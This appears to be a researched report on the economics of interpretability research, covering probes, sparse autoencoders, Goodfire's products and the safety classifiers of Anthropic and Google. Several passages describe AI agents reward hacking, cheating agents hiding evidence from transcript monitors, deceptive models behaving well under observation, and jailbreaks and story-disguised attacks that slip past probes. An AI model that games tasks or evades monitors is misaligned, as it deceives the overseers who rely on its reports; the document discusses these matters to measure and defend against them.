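# Who pays for interpretability: commercial funding of research and tools for understanding neural networks

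## What is applied interpretability, and what does it cost to do?

Interpretability is machine-learning research into what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and a growing number of scientific tools. In its most ambitious strand, mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse-engineer a network's internal parts and the computations they carry out. Applied interpretability uses knowledge of a network's internal workings for practical tasks such as monitoring, debugging or auditing a model. The work needs specialist staff and sometimes a great deal of computing, but outsiders can often reuse the published results at little cost, so it is not obvious who has a reason to pay for it.

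### Why nobody can simply read a neural network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed, and a typical language model has billions of them. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, so they change with every sentence a user types. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of several thousand numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in that list. The length of the list is the model's width.

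Anyone who holds the weights can inspect all of these numbers, but training only adjusts them until the outputs are good and leaves no record of what any of them stands for. A neuron, the smallest unit in a layer, usually doesn't represent just one thing. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. The network gives each concept a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular blend of many neurons, and keeps these directions nearly at right angles to one another. One neuron may then respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers use the word "feature" for a pattern of activations that corresponds to something a person can name, and much of their effort goes into finding features.

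### Four tools, with a detector for personal data as the example

Goodfire, a start-up founded in 2024 that sells interpretability research and tools, worked with the Japanese internet company Rakuten to build a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in the messages people send to a chatbot. The detector is meant to catch this information before any other system processes the messages. The details below come from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025).

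A **probe** is a small classifier that learns to detect one property from a model's activations. Goodfire ran example messages through Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that works alongside the main chatbot, and recorded the list of activations, h, for each token at a middle layer. The classifier learned to map h to a label: name, address, phone number, email address or none. The simplest kind of probe computes p = σ(θ·h), which multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. Llama's weights don't change. Goodfire trained the probes on invented messages because real ones contain real people's data.

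A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that learns to represent activations as a few active features out of a large learned set. An encoder turns h into a much longer list, z = TopK(W·h), keeping the k largest entries and setting the rest to zero. A decoder tries to rebuild h from z, and training reduces the error between h and the copy. Goodfire's version had 32,768 features, eight for every number in h. Training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so people (or another language model) must afterwards inspect the texts that activate a feature and name it. A probe can then read z instead of h. Goodfire found that such probes held up better when moved from invented to real messages, although a small model that the team had trained specifically for the task matched or beat them.

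**Steering** means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its behaviour. It can stop a model from reciting personal data it memorised in training. In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on emails from the energy company Enron, then prompted them for particular people's addresses. They used probes to choose a layer, trained a sparse autoencoder there, and tried two interventions. One set the features most active on email addresses to zero. The other shifted the features along a chosen direction, z′ = z + αv, where α sets the strength and v might be the average difference between texts with and without an address. Leakage fell from 5.15% to as low as 0.0%, and the models kept over 99.4% of their usefulness by the team's own measure. The researchers tested only email addresses, in models they had themselves trained on the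 data.

**Circuit tracing** means finding the chain of internal parts that together produce a behaviour. In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.7 billion weights on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one personal detail, such as whether an arrest happened in Berlin or New York, and scored each internal connection by how much it mattered to predicting the right detail. They took the top 5% or 1% of connections, narrowed those to the ones that names, locations and race had in common, and set them to zero or to their average value. In one model, the share of the training data's personal details that an attacker could extract fell from 8.5% to 1.2%, while the model became slightly worse at predicting text. The abstract reports a reduction of up to 65% and the results section one of 80% to 86%, so the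 exact size of the effect is unclear.

All of these methods work on a model that already exists. Interpretability-guided training, which Goodfire calls "intentional design", instead uses signals from inside a model to shape what it learns, for example by using a probe's output as a reward.

### The state of the science in 2026

The tools are better at detecting and adjusting than at explaining. Probes have become ordinary engineering for some properties. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for example, deals with data storage and very long inputs for Google's main family of models. Steering does change behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues list uses from safety to faster inference, but researchers still dispute which method does it best. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) defends sparse autoencoders against simpler baselines, months after the interpretability team at Google DeepMind,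 Google's AI laboratory, reported in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given fundamental research on them a lower priority. No tool yet yields an explanation with a guarantee. Methods for locating the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour lack formal assurances, as Zhang and colleagues concede, and people who then intervene on those parts often rely on a single method. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists further problems: different sets of features may fit the same activations, one concept may split into many features, circuits may be incomplete, and people bring their own biases to the labels. It also denies that a probe alone is a mechanistic explanation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly argues that information a probe can read need not drive the model's behaviour. The right unit of analysis is also unsettled, and *Language Model Circuits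 Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for going back to ordinary neurons. In November, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) questioned how the field gets from evidence to conclusions. Most of these problems are tolerable for a company that wants to filter phone numbers, because it can check the detector against labelled messages, but not for an auditor who has to rule out a hidden tendency in a model.

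### What the work costs

The first expense is staff. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, published in July 2025, the company's chief executive, Eric Ho, guessed that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. His guess is now over a year old, but if it was roughly right, AI developers, start-ups and universities were all recruiting from a very small pool.

Computing is easier to put numbers on. Take a model of width 8,192 that stores each activation in two bytes. Saving one layer's activations for a billion tokens requires

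1,000,000,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 16.4 trillion bytes,

or about 16 terabytes. If the model had 80 layers, saving all of them would take about 1.3 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes).

A real case gave similar figures. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* described collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had made public. One layer's activations for 3 billion tokens filled about 33 terabytes, or 11 terabytes per billion tokens. This is somewhat below 16, as expected, because Goodfire had compressed its files. Ten machines, each with eight graphics processors (GPUs) and each handling 14,000 tokens a second, needed six hours, or about 480 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost less than $1,500.

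The engineering behind that run probably cost much more. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would have taken closer to a week on the same hardware, or over 13,000 GPU-hours. To run large models efficiently, software mixes tokens from unrelated documents, splits long documents into chunks and spreads the arithmetic over several processors. Goodfire's engineers had to modify one such program to copy out activations without slowing the model down, while keeping track of which token each activation came from. A group has to pay engineers before this kind of work saves any computing, and if it studies one model only once, it may never recover the expense.

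Training sparse autoencoders can take far more computing than collecting the activations they are trained on. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of an image generator, producing the images and extracting the activations took about 11 GPU-hours, while training all the autoencoders took about 672. The features must then be named. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, reports a cost of $28.76 for having a language model judge 141 features and estimates roughly $420 for a full set of 2,048. At the same rate of about 20 cents per feature, the 32,768 features in the Rakuten project would cost about $6,700, though the rate might well differ for a text model. Probes are cheaper. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*,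 once the activations are on disk, Google's engineers can train a probe on a small set of chips instead of the much larger installation that a full Gemini model occupies.

Complete toolkits are at the other extreme. Building *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models, took over 20% as much computing as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and involved saving about 20 petabytes of activations. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), involved about 110 petabytes of data and the training of more than a trillion parameters. Google DeepMind released both for free.

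Applied interpretability also requires white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and activations as well as its inputs and outputs, and this is not always for sale. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), which proposes a shared computing service for researchers, points out that commercial services for querying a model do not expose its activations. Open models provide this access, but running one with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of GPU memory. For a closed model, an outsider needs the developer's permission. The most thorough arrangement is an embedded assessment, in which outside researchers work inside an AI developer with access to its models and records.

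### Who might pay

Six kinds of payer recur in discussions of the field, and they want different things.

| Payer | What the money buys | What the payer expects in return |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer, from its own budget | An in-house team with access to unreleased models | Better or safer models, early knowledge, a good reputation |
| Equity investor | Shares in an interpretability company | A rise in the value of the shares |
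| Customer | A tool or a project, such as a personal-data detector | A result that beats the alternatives on price or quality |
| Audit client | An outside examination of a model | A finding that regulators, buyers or the public will believe |
| Consortium of companies | Shared tools or standards, out of members' fees | Something all members need and none would fund alone |
| Grant-maker | Research, training or public infrastructure | Public benefit, usually as open publications and tools |

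Goodfire announced its third round of funding on 5 February 2026. According to AI Engineer's company profile, *Goodfire*, investors paid $150 million for shares in that round and valued the whole company at $1.25 billion. Neither figure measures the company's sales to customers.

The payers also differ in how long they can wait for results. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, imagined that his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks. He wrote that he would rely on large-scale behavioural testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment, because he did not yet have a safety success story to point to. That kind of investment might suit a grant-maker or a rich developer, but it is of little use to a customer with a problem to solve this quarter.

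A spillover is a benefit of research that goes to people who did not pay for it. For example, *Circuit Insights* (2025) reused Google's Gemma Scope tools and needed only about five hours on a single GPU to collect the activations it analyzed. Appropriability is the share of an invention's value that its maker can capture, and it tends to be higher for a detector sold under contract than for a published method that any competitor can copy. A cross-subsidy pays for research out of the profits or capital of another line of business, so a developer with a popular chatbot can keep a research team that sells nothing. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose named in its charter alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one.

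## What will customers pay for?

A business that buys an interpretability tool expects it to do some job better or more cheaply than the alternatives. Goodfire's products are a good test of whether such tools can do this, because they range from small detectors to biomedical research. Goodfire's *Customer Stories* divides the work into designing and monitoring models, and extracting scientific knowledge from them. Most of the performance figures below come from Goodfire, which chose both the tools and the comparisons.

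### Monitoring deployed models

A company that lets an AI agent (a language model that can take actions, such as running programs) write code or handle its accounts needs to know when the agent misbehaves. Staff can't read every transcript of the agent's work. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) mentions an investigation at Anthropic that involved 481 million transcripts. A common substitute is a monitor, a second language model that reads and judges the transcripts. Running a monitor is expensive because it has to process everything the agent wrote, and an agent that cheats may leave the evidence out of the transcript.

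Goodfire's alternative is a probe for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a shortcut that its designers did not want, such as copying the answer key. The researchers started from simple invented code examples, recorded the model's activations h, and subtracted one average from another:

d = (average h on cheating examples) − (average h on honest examples).

The result is a direction d in the space of activations. For any new token, the score s = d·h rises as the model's internal state h becomes more like the cheating examples. To find out what the direction represented, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One was about computer makers who tune their machines for speed tests, and another was about an image-processing program that hid information it would need later. Neither is much like a coding exercise, so the direction probably reflects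 more than a quirk of the invented examples.

Goodfire then tested three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three sets of agent tasks. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, and reports that its probes caught cases that monitors of the models' written reasoning had missed. But its definition of reward hacking was broad, and included reasoning about hidden tests and reproducing a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem independently. A customer who worries mainly about theft or deleted files would probably count far fewer attempts as bad.

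Any engineer with the activations and some examples can build this detector by subtracting two averages, which is about as simple as a probe can be and doesn't require reverse-engineering the model. Interpretability's contribution was to check what the signal meant.

Probes need little extra computation because the agent's model has already computed the activations. In a model of width 4,096, a linear probe needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each activation. A judge with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token, using the usual estimate of two per weight. On the podcast Latent Space, Goodfire's staff described probes that add almost no delay and safety filters that work on each token while the model is running. Prices don't fall in proportion to the arithmetic, because the seller must also get the activations, keep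 the service running and make a profit.

Most customers of closed models don't have access to activations, so they can't use tools that require them. A hosting company that runs open models does have access, which may explain why Goodfire offers a monitoring tool on Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. The developers of closed models also have access, but they can build their own probes. Anthropic already uses probes to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user, as Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*.

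Interpretability tools also compete with many products that never look inside a model. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the start-up investor Y Combinator has funded 106 companies connected with monitoring agents. Apollo Research, which studies misbehaviour in AI models, launched a tool called Watcher in February 2026. It checks a coding agent's next action for risks such as leaked data or unauthorised deletion of files before the agent carries it out. Since Watcher needs only the proposed action, it works with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whose activations customers can't see.

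Experts quoted in the same article disagree about which signal to trust. Goodfire's approach relies on internal activations because they are harder to fake than outward behaviour. The head of Embroidery, another monitoring company, considers written reasoning the most reliable sign of trouble, and the technology blogger Simon Willison prefers detailed network logs to AI monitors of any kind. Logs are a strong alternative for some jobs, because they can show that an agent contacted a forbidden server and are hard for the agent to explain away. They would be much less useful against an agent that wrote a program to pass the tests without solving the problem. A probe for cheating would help more in that case.

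### What false alarms do to the saving

Goodfire launched its tool on Baseten in October 2026. According to reports of the launch, checking 1,500 sessions cost $51, compared with $233 for a language-model monitor. The tool reportedly caught 94% of bad sessions and wrongly flagged 8.7% of good ones. These figures are second-hand and come from a single comparison, so the calculation below illustrates the trade-off but doesn't predict what any customer would pay.

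Suppose that 1% of sessions are bad. Among 1,500 there are then 15 bad sessions and 1,485 good ones, and the tool raises

0.94 × 15 ≈ 14 true alarms and 0.087 × 1,485 ≈ 129 false ones.

About nine in ten alarms are false. The tool saves $182 in checking costs, or about $1.41 for each of the 129 false alarms. If someone reviews every alarm and dismissing a false one costs $1.41, the saving is gone. At a labour cost of $40 an hour, $1.41 pays for about two minutes, which isn't long for reading an agent's session.

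That threshold assumes a rival with no false alarms, and the language-model monitor will have some of its own. Let f be the share of good sessions that the rival wrongly flags and c the cost in dollars of reviewing a false alarm. If both monitors catch the same number of bad sessions, the probe's net saving is

182 − c × 1,485 × (0.087 − f).

| Share of good sessions the rival wrongly flags | Rival's false alarms | Extra false alarms from the probe | Review cost at which the saving disappears |
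|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 129 | $1.41 |
| 3% | 45 | 85 | $2.15 |
| 6% | 89 | 40 | $4.54 |
| 8.7% | 129 | 0 | No such cost |

A buyer therefore needs the rival's error rates to interpret the $182. If the two monitors catch different numbers of bad sessions, the buyer also has to count the harm from the sessions each one misses. Where an agent can delete a database, that harm could easily outweigh everything else in the calculation.

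The customer can also combine the two monitors by sending only the probe's alarms to the language model. At $233 for 1,500 sessions, the language model costs about 15.5 cents a session, so checking the 143 flagged sessions adds about $22. That brings the total to $73, less than a third of what it costs to run the language model on every session, and fewer false alarms reach a person. The second check may throw out a few true alarms, and it can't recover the bad sessions that the probe missed. Apollo's Watcher has a similar design, with a fast general filter that passes suspicious activity to a more specialised check.

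The share of bad sessions affects the result more than any of this. If half the sessions were bad, which is the low end of the range Goodfire found for reward hacking, the same tool would raise about 705 true alarms and 65 false ones, so about nine in ten alarms would be correct. Such monitoring is therefore probably worth more to a developer whose training tasks invite cheating than to a bank whose agents rarely misbehave.

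### Finding personal data

Rakuten's detector does a more routine job, finding personal data in messages. Web Directions' *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a summary of an interview with Goodfire's staff, describes it as a production system that classifies individual tokens in several languages. According to Goodfire, Rakuten can now filter out personal data before later systems process the messages, and the detector's probes cost 15 to 500 times less than language-model judges that perform comparably. When the judge and the probe used the same model, the probe did much better. A customer could presumably get a better judge by paying for a larger model.

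The range of 15 to 500 matters less to a customer than it seems, because a tool that costs a fifteenth as much as the judge already saves 93% of the bill, and one that costs a five-hundredth as much saves 99.8%. A company that spends $100,000 a month on judging messages would save over $93,000 a month with either tool. A company that spends $1,000 a month would save less than $1,000, which would hardly pay for a custom project. Cheap detection therefore sells best to businesses with a large volume of messages.

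Those businesses have other cheap options. Software that looks for fixed patterns, such as an @ sign between two strings of letters, finds most email addresses at almost no cost, although it has more trouble with names and street addresses. Businesses could also use the small, specially trained language model that did at least as well as the probes in Goodfire's own test.

*Speculative Probing* (2026), a paper on cheap monitoring, gives some idea of how much a probe's design matters. It considers a hypothetical developer that wants to train on users' queries but exclude any that contain personal data. The researchers took long documents without personal data and inserted an invented document containing some into half of them, with each text cut to 2,048 tokens. They trained detectors on the activations of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, using 1,000 examples, and tested them on 100 more.

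One detector compressed each document into a single list of numbers before classifying it, and reached 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing between two classes of equal size. A phone number occupies only a few of the 2,048 tokens, so the compression loses most of the signal. Two other detectors kept track of position, and both reached 100%. The first detector had 8.4 million trainable parameters and the smallest successful one had about 8,200, so extra capacity did not make up for losing track of position.

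The perfect scores may overstate accuracy. A detector that was actually 97% accurate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 100 test documents right. The inserted passages may also have differed in style from the text around them, so a detector could have learned to detect the change in style instead of the personal data. Real customer messages, with typing errors and incomplete addresses, are a harder test.

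Rakuten's product needs a probe, not an explanation of how a model processes an address. It is unclear whether a sparse autoencoder improves the probe enough to justify the extra training. Goodfire reported better transfer to real data, which suggests that it does for this task. But the staff interviewed for Web Directions' summary also discussed detection tasks in which sparse autoencoders do worse than probes on raw activations. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 overview for lay readers, concludes that attempts to put feature maps to practical use, such as lie detection, generally failed to beat simpler methods. On present evidence, a sensible buyer would ask for a probe on raw activations first and pay for the autoencoder only if that probe failed on real messages.

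### Platforms for inspecting and editing models

Unlike a detector, which does one job, a platform lets customers investigate their own problems. Goodfire's first platform was Ember, which Balsam, Deng and colleagues (2024) announced in *Goodfire Ember*. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, describes it as a hosted service that let customers' programs adjust features inside a model or use them to build classifiers. Goodfire collected activations from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and trained sparse autoencoders on them, so customers avoided the engineering that makes this work expensive.

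The cheapest alternative to Ember was a written instruction. A business that wants its chatbot to sound more formal can strengthen a feature for formal language, or it can tell the chatbot to be formal, which costs almost nothing and works on closed models too. If instructions fail, the business can train the model further on examples. To be worth buying, steering has to be more precise or more dependable than both. It also depends on features matching their labels, and researchers have often found that they don't. Astral Codex Ten recounts that a feature a team had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion. Turning that feature up or down would have unexpected effects. Ember therefore required a better understanding of a model than Rakuten's detector does, in an area where the science was weaker.

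Ember also had to compete with Goodfire's own free releases. On 10 January 2025, less than three weeks after the launch, Goodfire announced open-source sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. A customer with enough engineers could download these and run them without Ember. For other customers, the remaining reason to pay was convenience, which other hosting companies can also supply.

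Silico, which followed in April 2026, is an AI agent that does some of an interpretability researcher's work. Given a research goal, it plans experiments, runs them across many computers, monitors progress and returns results that a person can inspect, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. Its methods include probes, sparse autoencoders, causal analysis (changing part of a model to see what depends on it) and data attribution (tracing a behaviour back to the training examples behind it). The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said that Silico had begun as an internal tool and cost enterprise customers $1,000 a month per user. He said that Goodfire's research engagements, in which its own engineers work on a customer's problem, can easily cost seven figures.

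A Silico seat costs $12,000 a year. If a researcher costs an employer $300,000 a year, the seat pays for itself if it saves 4% of that person's time, or about two weeks. The customer could instead give a general-purpose coding agent the free interpretability libraries, so Silico needs to be better at research than that combination, though at $1,000 a month, a modest advantage could be enough. The fee is harder to justify for a company with no researchers, because someone must still decide whether an experiment has answered the question.

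Goodfire promises more from Silico than time savings. Its product page *Large Language Models* says that customers can predict failures that standard tests miss and correct them without retraining the model from scratch. A buyer could test the first claim fairly by holding back a list of known failures, then comparing what Silico predicts with what a team of ordinary testers finds in the same number of hours.

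Goodfire has at least one result to support the second claim. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, its February 2026 funding announcement, says the company halved a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* describes the method as combining probes with reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. The method therefore again relied largely on a detector, this time as a training signal. A customer would also want to know how much conventional training with the same budget could have reduced hallucinations.

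### Discovery from scientific models

Scientific customers, such as biologists, hope to discover properties that nobody has named yet, and a probe can't do this because it needs labelled examples of the property it detects. Goodfire starts with a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data such as DNA sequences. Researchers search the model's activations for patterns that matter to its predictions, work out what the patterns correspond to in biology, and then test that interpretation on fresh data.

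In an early demonstration described in a paper co-written by Tom McGrath, now Goodfire's chief scientist, researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster, according to Goodfire. The lesson is easy to check in chess, by testing whether the player then finds the program's moves, but the same check in medicine may take years and require patients.

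Goodfire worked with the Arc Institute on Evo 2, the institute's model of DNA. In SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), Arc's co-founder Patrick Hsu said that Goodfire's tools had helped extract new biological concepts and speed up discovery. Hsu was speaking as a satisfied partner in a funding announcement, and he didn't name the concepts. Goodfire published *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* in August 2025. The evolutionary tree is a useful test case because biologists already know much of it from comparing genomes, so they can tell whether the method works. For the same reason, recovering the tree isn't much of a discovery, and no laboratory would pay to learn it.

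Goodfire also worked with Prima Mente, a company that had built an epigenetic model, one trained on the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Goodfire says that by studying the model it identified a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease in the body) for detecting Alzheimer's. In its funding announcement, carried by SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

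A sceptical buyer would check whether ordinary statistics could find the same biomarkers in the same samples. Researchers can measure many known properties of each sample and fit a simple classifier to them, without a foundation model. If this finds the same biomarkers, interpretability was an expensive way to find them. If nobody had thought to measure the property before researchers studied the model, Goodfire can credibly claim that interpretability led to a discovery. Either way, the biomarkers still have to work on patients from other clinics, whose samples were not used to train the model or identify the biomarkers.

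Goodfire has worked with Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, on a resource for genetic variants. A person's genome differs from the standard reference in millions of small ways, and a clinic has to decide which of these variants might cause disease. Existing software already scores variants, so another score would need to be more accurate to attract a buyer. A doctor learns from a score only that a variant looks harmful, whereas a reliable explanation of which biological function it disrupts might suggest a further test or a treatment. Doctors could check the resource's accuracy on variants that specialists have already classified, provided the model had not learned from those classifications. They would need a separate study to determine whether the explanations improve decisions.

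These projects have the strongest case for needing mechanistic understanding, because the customer is paying for the explanation itself. Even so, a partial explanation can be enough. A biomarker that holds up in new patients is useful even if nobody understands the rest of the network, and doctors can verify it without looking at the network.

But that independence makes discoveries awkward to sell. Once a biomarker appears in a published paper, a laboratory may be able to test for it without buying anything from Goodfire. A research fee pays the company once. To earn more from a successful result, Goodfire would need a patent or a share of the partner's later income, and either might take years to produce any money.

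### Paying customers, partners and pilots

An organisation that Goodfire calls a "partner" may pay the full price, pay a reduced price, contribute data, or only write a paper with the company.

| Organisation | Work with Goodfire | What is public about the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Rakuten | Detector for personal data | In use at the company; Goodfire describes a partnership to evaluate the method |
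| Baseten | Monitoring tool for deployed models | A channel for reaching customers, who may or may not buy |
| Microsoft | Deployment of Goodfire's technology | Named as a partner in the February 2026 announcement, with no project described |
| Arc Institute | Research on Evo 2 | An early collaborator |
| Prima Mente | Alzheimer's biomarkers | A research partner |
| Mayo Clinic | Genomic medicine | A research partner |
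| Radical AI | Materials science | Listed by Goodfire under partnerships |

Rakuten is the strongest evidence of demand, because it used the tool on its own messages. But it may not have paid full price, since first customers often get special terms in return for publicity. The February announcement also invites a few "design partners" who want custom models. In the software business, that term usually means early users who help shape a product, often at a discount or for free.

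The same announcement mentions customers but gives no revenue. Two prices are public, $1,000 a month for a seat and seven figures for a large engagement, but the number of buyers at each price is not. In May 2026, Goodfire announced SOC 2 Type II certification, an outside audit of data security that corporate buyers often demand. The certification is one sign that Goodfire is courting large companies, but it doesn't show how much the company has sold.

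Selling engagements and selling seats would be very different businesses. One engagement at $1 million brings in as much as 83 Silico seats do in a year, but it takes up the time of specialists who are hard to hire, so income from engagements can grow only about as fast as the staff. Income from seats doesn't have that limit. If enough customers can get useful answers from Silico without a Goodfire engineer's help, the company could earn a software firm's margins. Otherwise, it will remain mostly a consultancy.

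## Why do AI developers pay for interpretability teams of their own?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all do interpretability research that no customer pays for directly. They fund it from what customers pay for their models and from capital supplied by investors or, in Google DeepMind's case, a parent company. A developer can profit from a tool it uses only on its own models, if the tool cuts costs or stops a bad release, whereas a start-up like Goodfire has to find a buyer for each tool. The developer's researchers also don't have to negotiate for white-box access.

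The three companies don't all mean the same thing by interpretability. According to the website Frontier Voices, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in October 2025 that the company's main strategy was to keep a model's written reasoning faithful. OpenAI leaves parts of that reasoning out of training, so that training can't teach the model to write reassuring thoughts. The strategy constrains the product, because ChatGPT shows users only summaries to keep their feedback away from the full reasoning. Pachocki called the approach "somewhat fragile". Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published much more on activations, and most of the evidence on returns comes from them.

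### Amodei's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave safety as his main reason for funding this research. A deceptive model may behave well under observation, so he wanted something like a brain scan that would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power. He set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, though he didn't define "most" or "problems". He also bet that a dependable "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), so the 2027 goal is presumably an intermediate step.

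He also gave a commercial reason, saying that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into "a unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions, such as mortgage lending, where the law requires explanations. He told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more in interpretability themselves. VentureBeat made the same case to corporate buyers, using the hypothetical example of a bank explaining to a customer why it denied a loan.

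Anthropic had already invested in Goodfire when the essay appeared. It has since used interpretability in a pre-release audit and put probes into production. This doesn't show what share of a model's problems its tools can find, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any measure of progress towards the target. Amodei's commercial prediction has come true, but the best-documented gain is a cheaper safety filter rather than the explanations for a bank's customers that he had in mind. Google published comparable work in the same month, so the gain isn't unique to Anthropic.

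### Cheaper safeguards

Developers screen conversations for people who want help with weapons or cyberattacks. The obvious way to do this is with a second language model, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* notes that this could double the cost of running the service if the second model is as capable as the first. Customers don't pay extra for screening, so the developer keeps any money it saves by screening more cheaply.

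Anthropic has published enough to estimate the saving. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked prompts and answers with separate language models and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced it in stages. They began with a classifier that judged each answer together with the question, which resisted attacks better but cost about 50% more than the old system, or roughly 36% of the main model's computing. Next, they had a small classifier screen everything and pass only suspicious conversations to a larger one. Together with newer models and better software, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4, to about 6.6%. Finally, they used a linear probe for the initial screening and combined a second probe with the larger classifier. The result was 40 times cheaper than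 the 36% version:

23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.9%.

Anthropic itself puts the extra computing at about 1%.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on running its models and screens all of the traffic. Cutting the added cost of screening from 23.7% to 0.9% would save it about $228 million a year, but most of that saving comes from the two-step arrangement and ordinary engineering. The probes account for the drop from 6.6% to 0.9%, or about $57 million, which would still pay for a large interpretability team. The estimate is rough because the systems guarded different models.

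The new system also interferes less with customers. The old one raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of conversations, or about 3,800 extra refusals per million. When Anthropic ran the new one silently on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of conversations, or about 500 per million.

Google's probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was the length of the prompts. A simple linear probe scores each token and averages the scores, so a 100-token request hidden in 900,000 tokens of computer code contributes about 0.01% of the average. Google's engineers could have trained on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive. They changed the arithmetic instead. Their preferred probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens,

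v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ ÷ Σ αⱼ (for j from t − 9 to t),

where vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is a learned weight for how much that token matters. The prompt's score is the highest v̄ₜ anywhere in it, so harmless text can no longer dilute a short attack.

| Classifier | Overall weighted error | Attacks missed in long prompts | Attacks missed when disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.06% | 20.65% |
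| Preferred probe | 2.64% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55.41% | 41.76% |
| Simple averaging probe | 6.18% | 99.13% | 47.56% |

The overall error counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By that measure, the preferred probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The paper also says that one variant outperformed every language model, but the variant's reported error of 2.50% is higher than Flash's. When the engineers used the probe for clear cases and sent only doubtful ones to Flash, the combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainties overlap.

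The findings shaped probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. These probes are a weak defence against a determined attacker. The preferred probe missed over 40% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and the engineers concede that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### Google DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders

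These probes are much simpler than sparse autoencoders, the tool on which Google DeepMind's interpretability team had spent much of 2024. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported a test of whether autoencoders helped with a task that people outside the field cared about. The task was to detect harmful intent in messages to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, even when the messages used unfamiliar tricks. The researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful requests carried a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's safety training. Some harmless messages contained alarming text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating it in capital letters. The researchers kept several jailbreaks and innocent tasks out of the training data.

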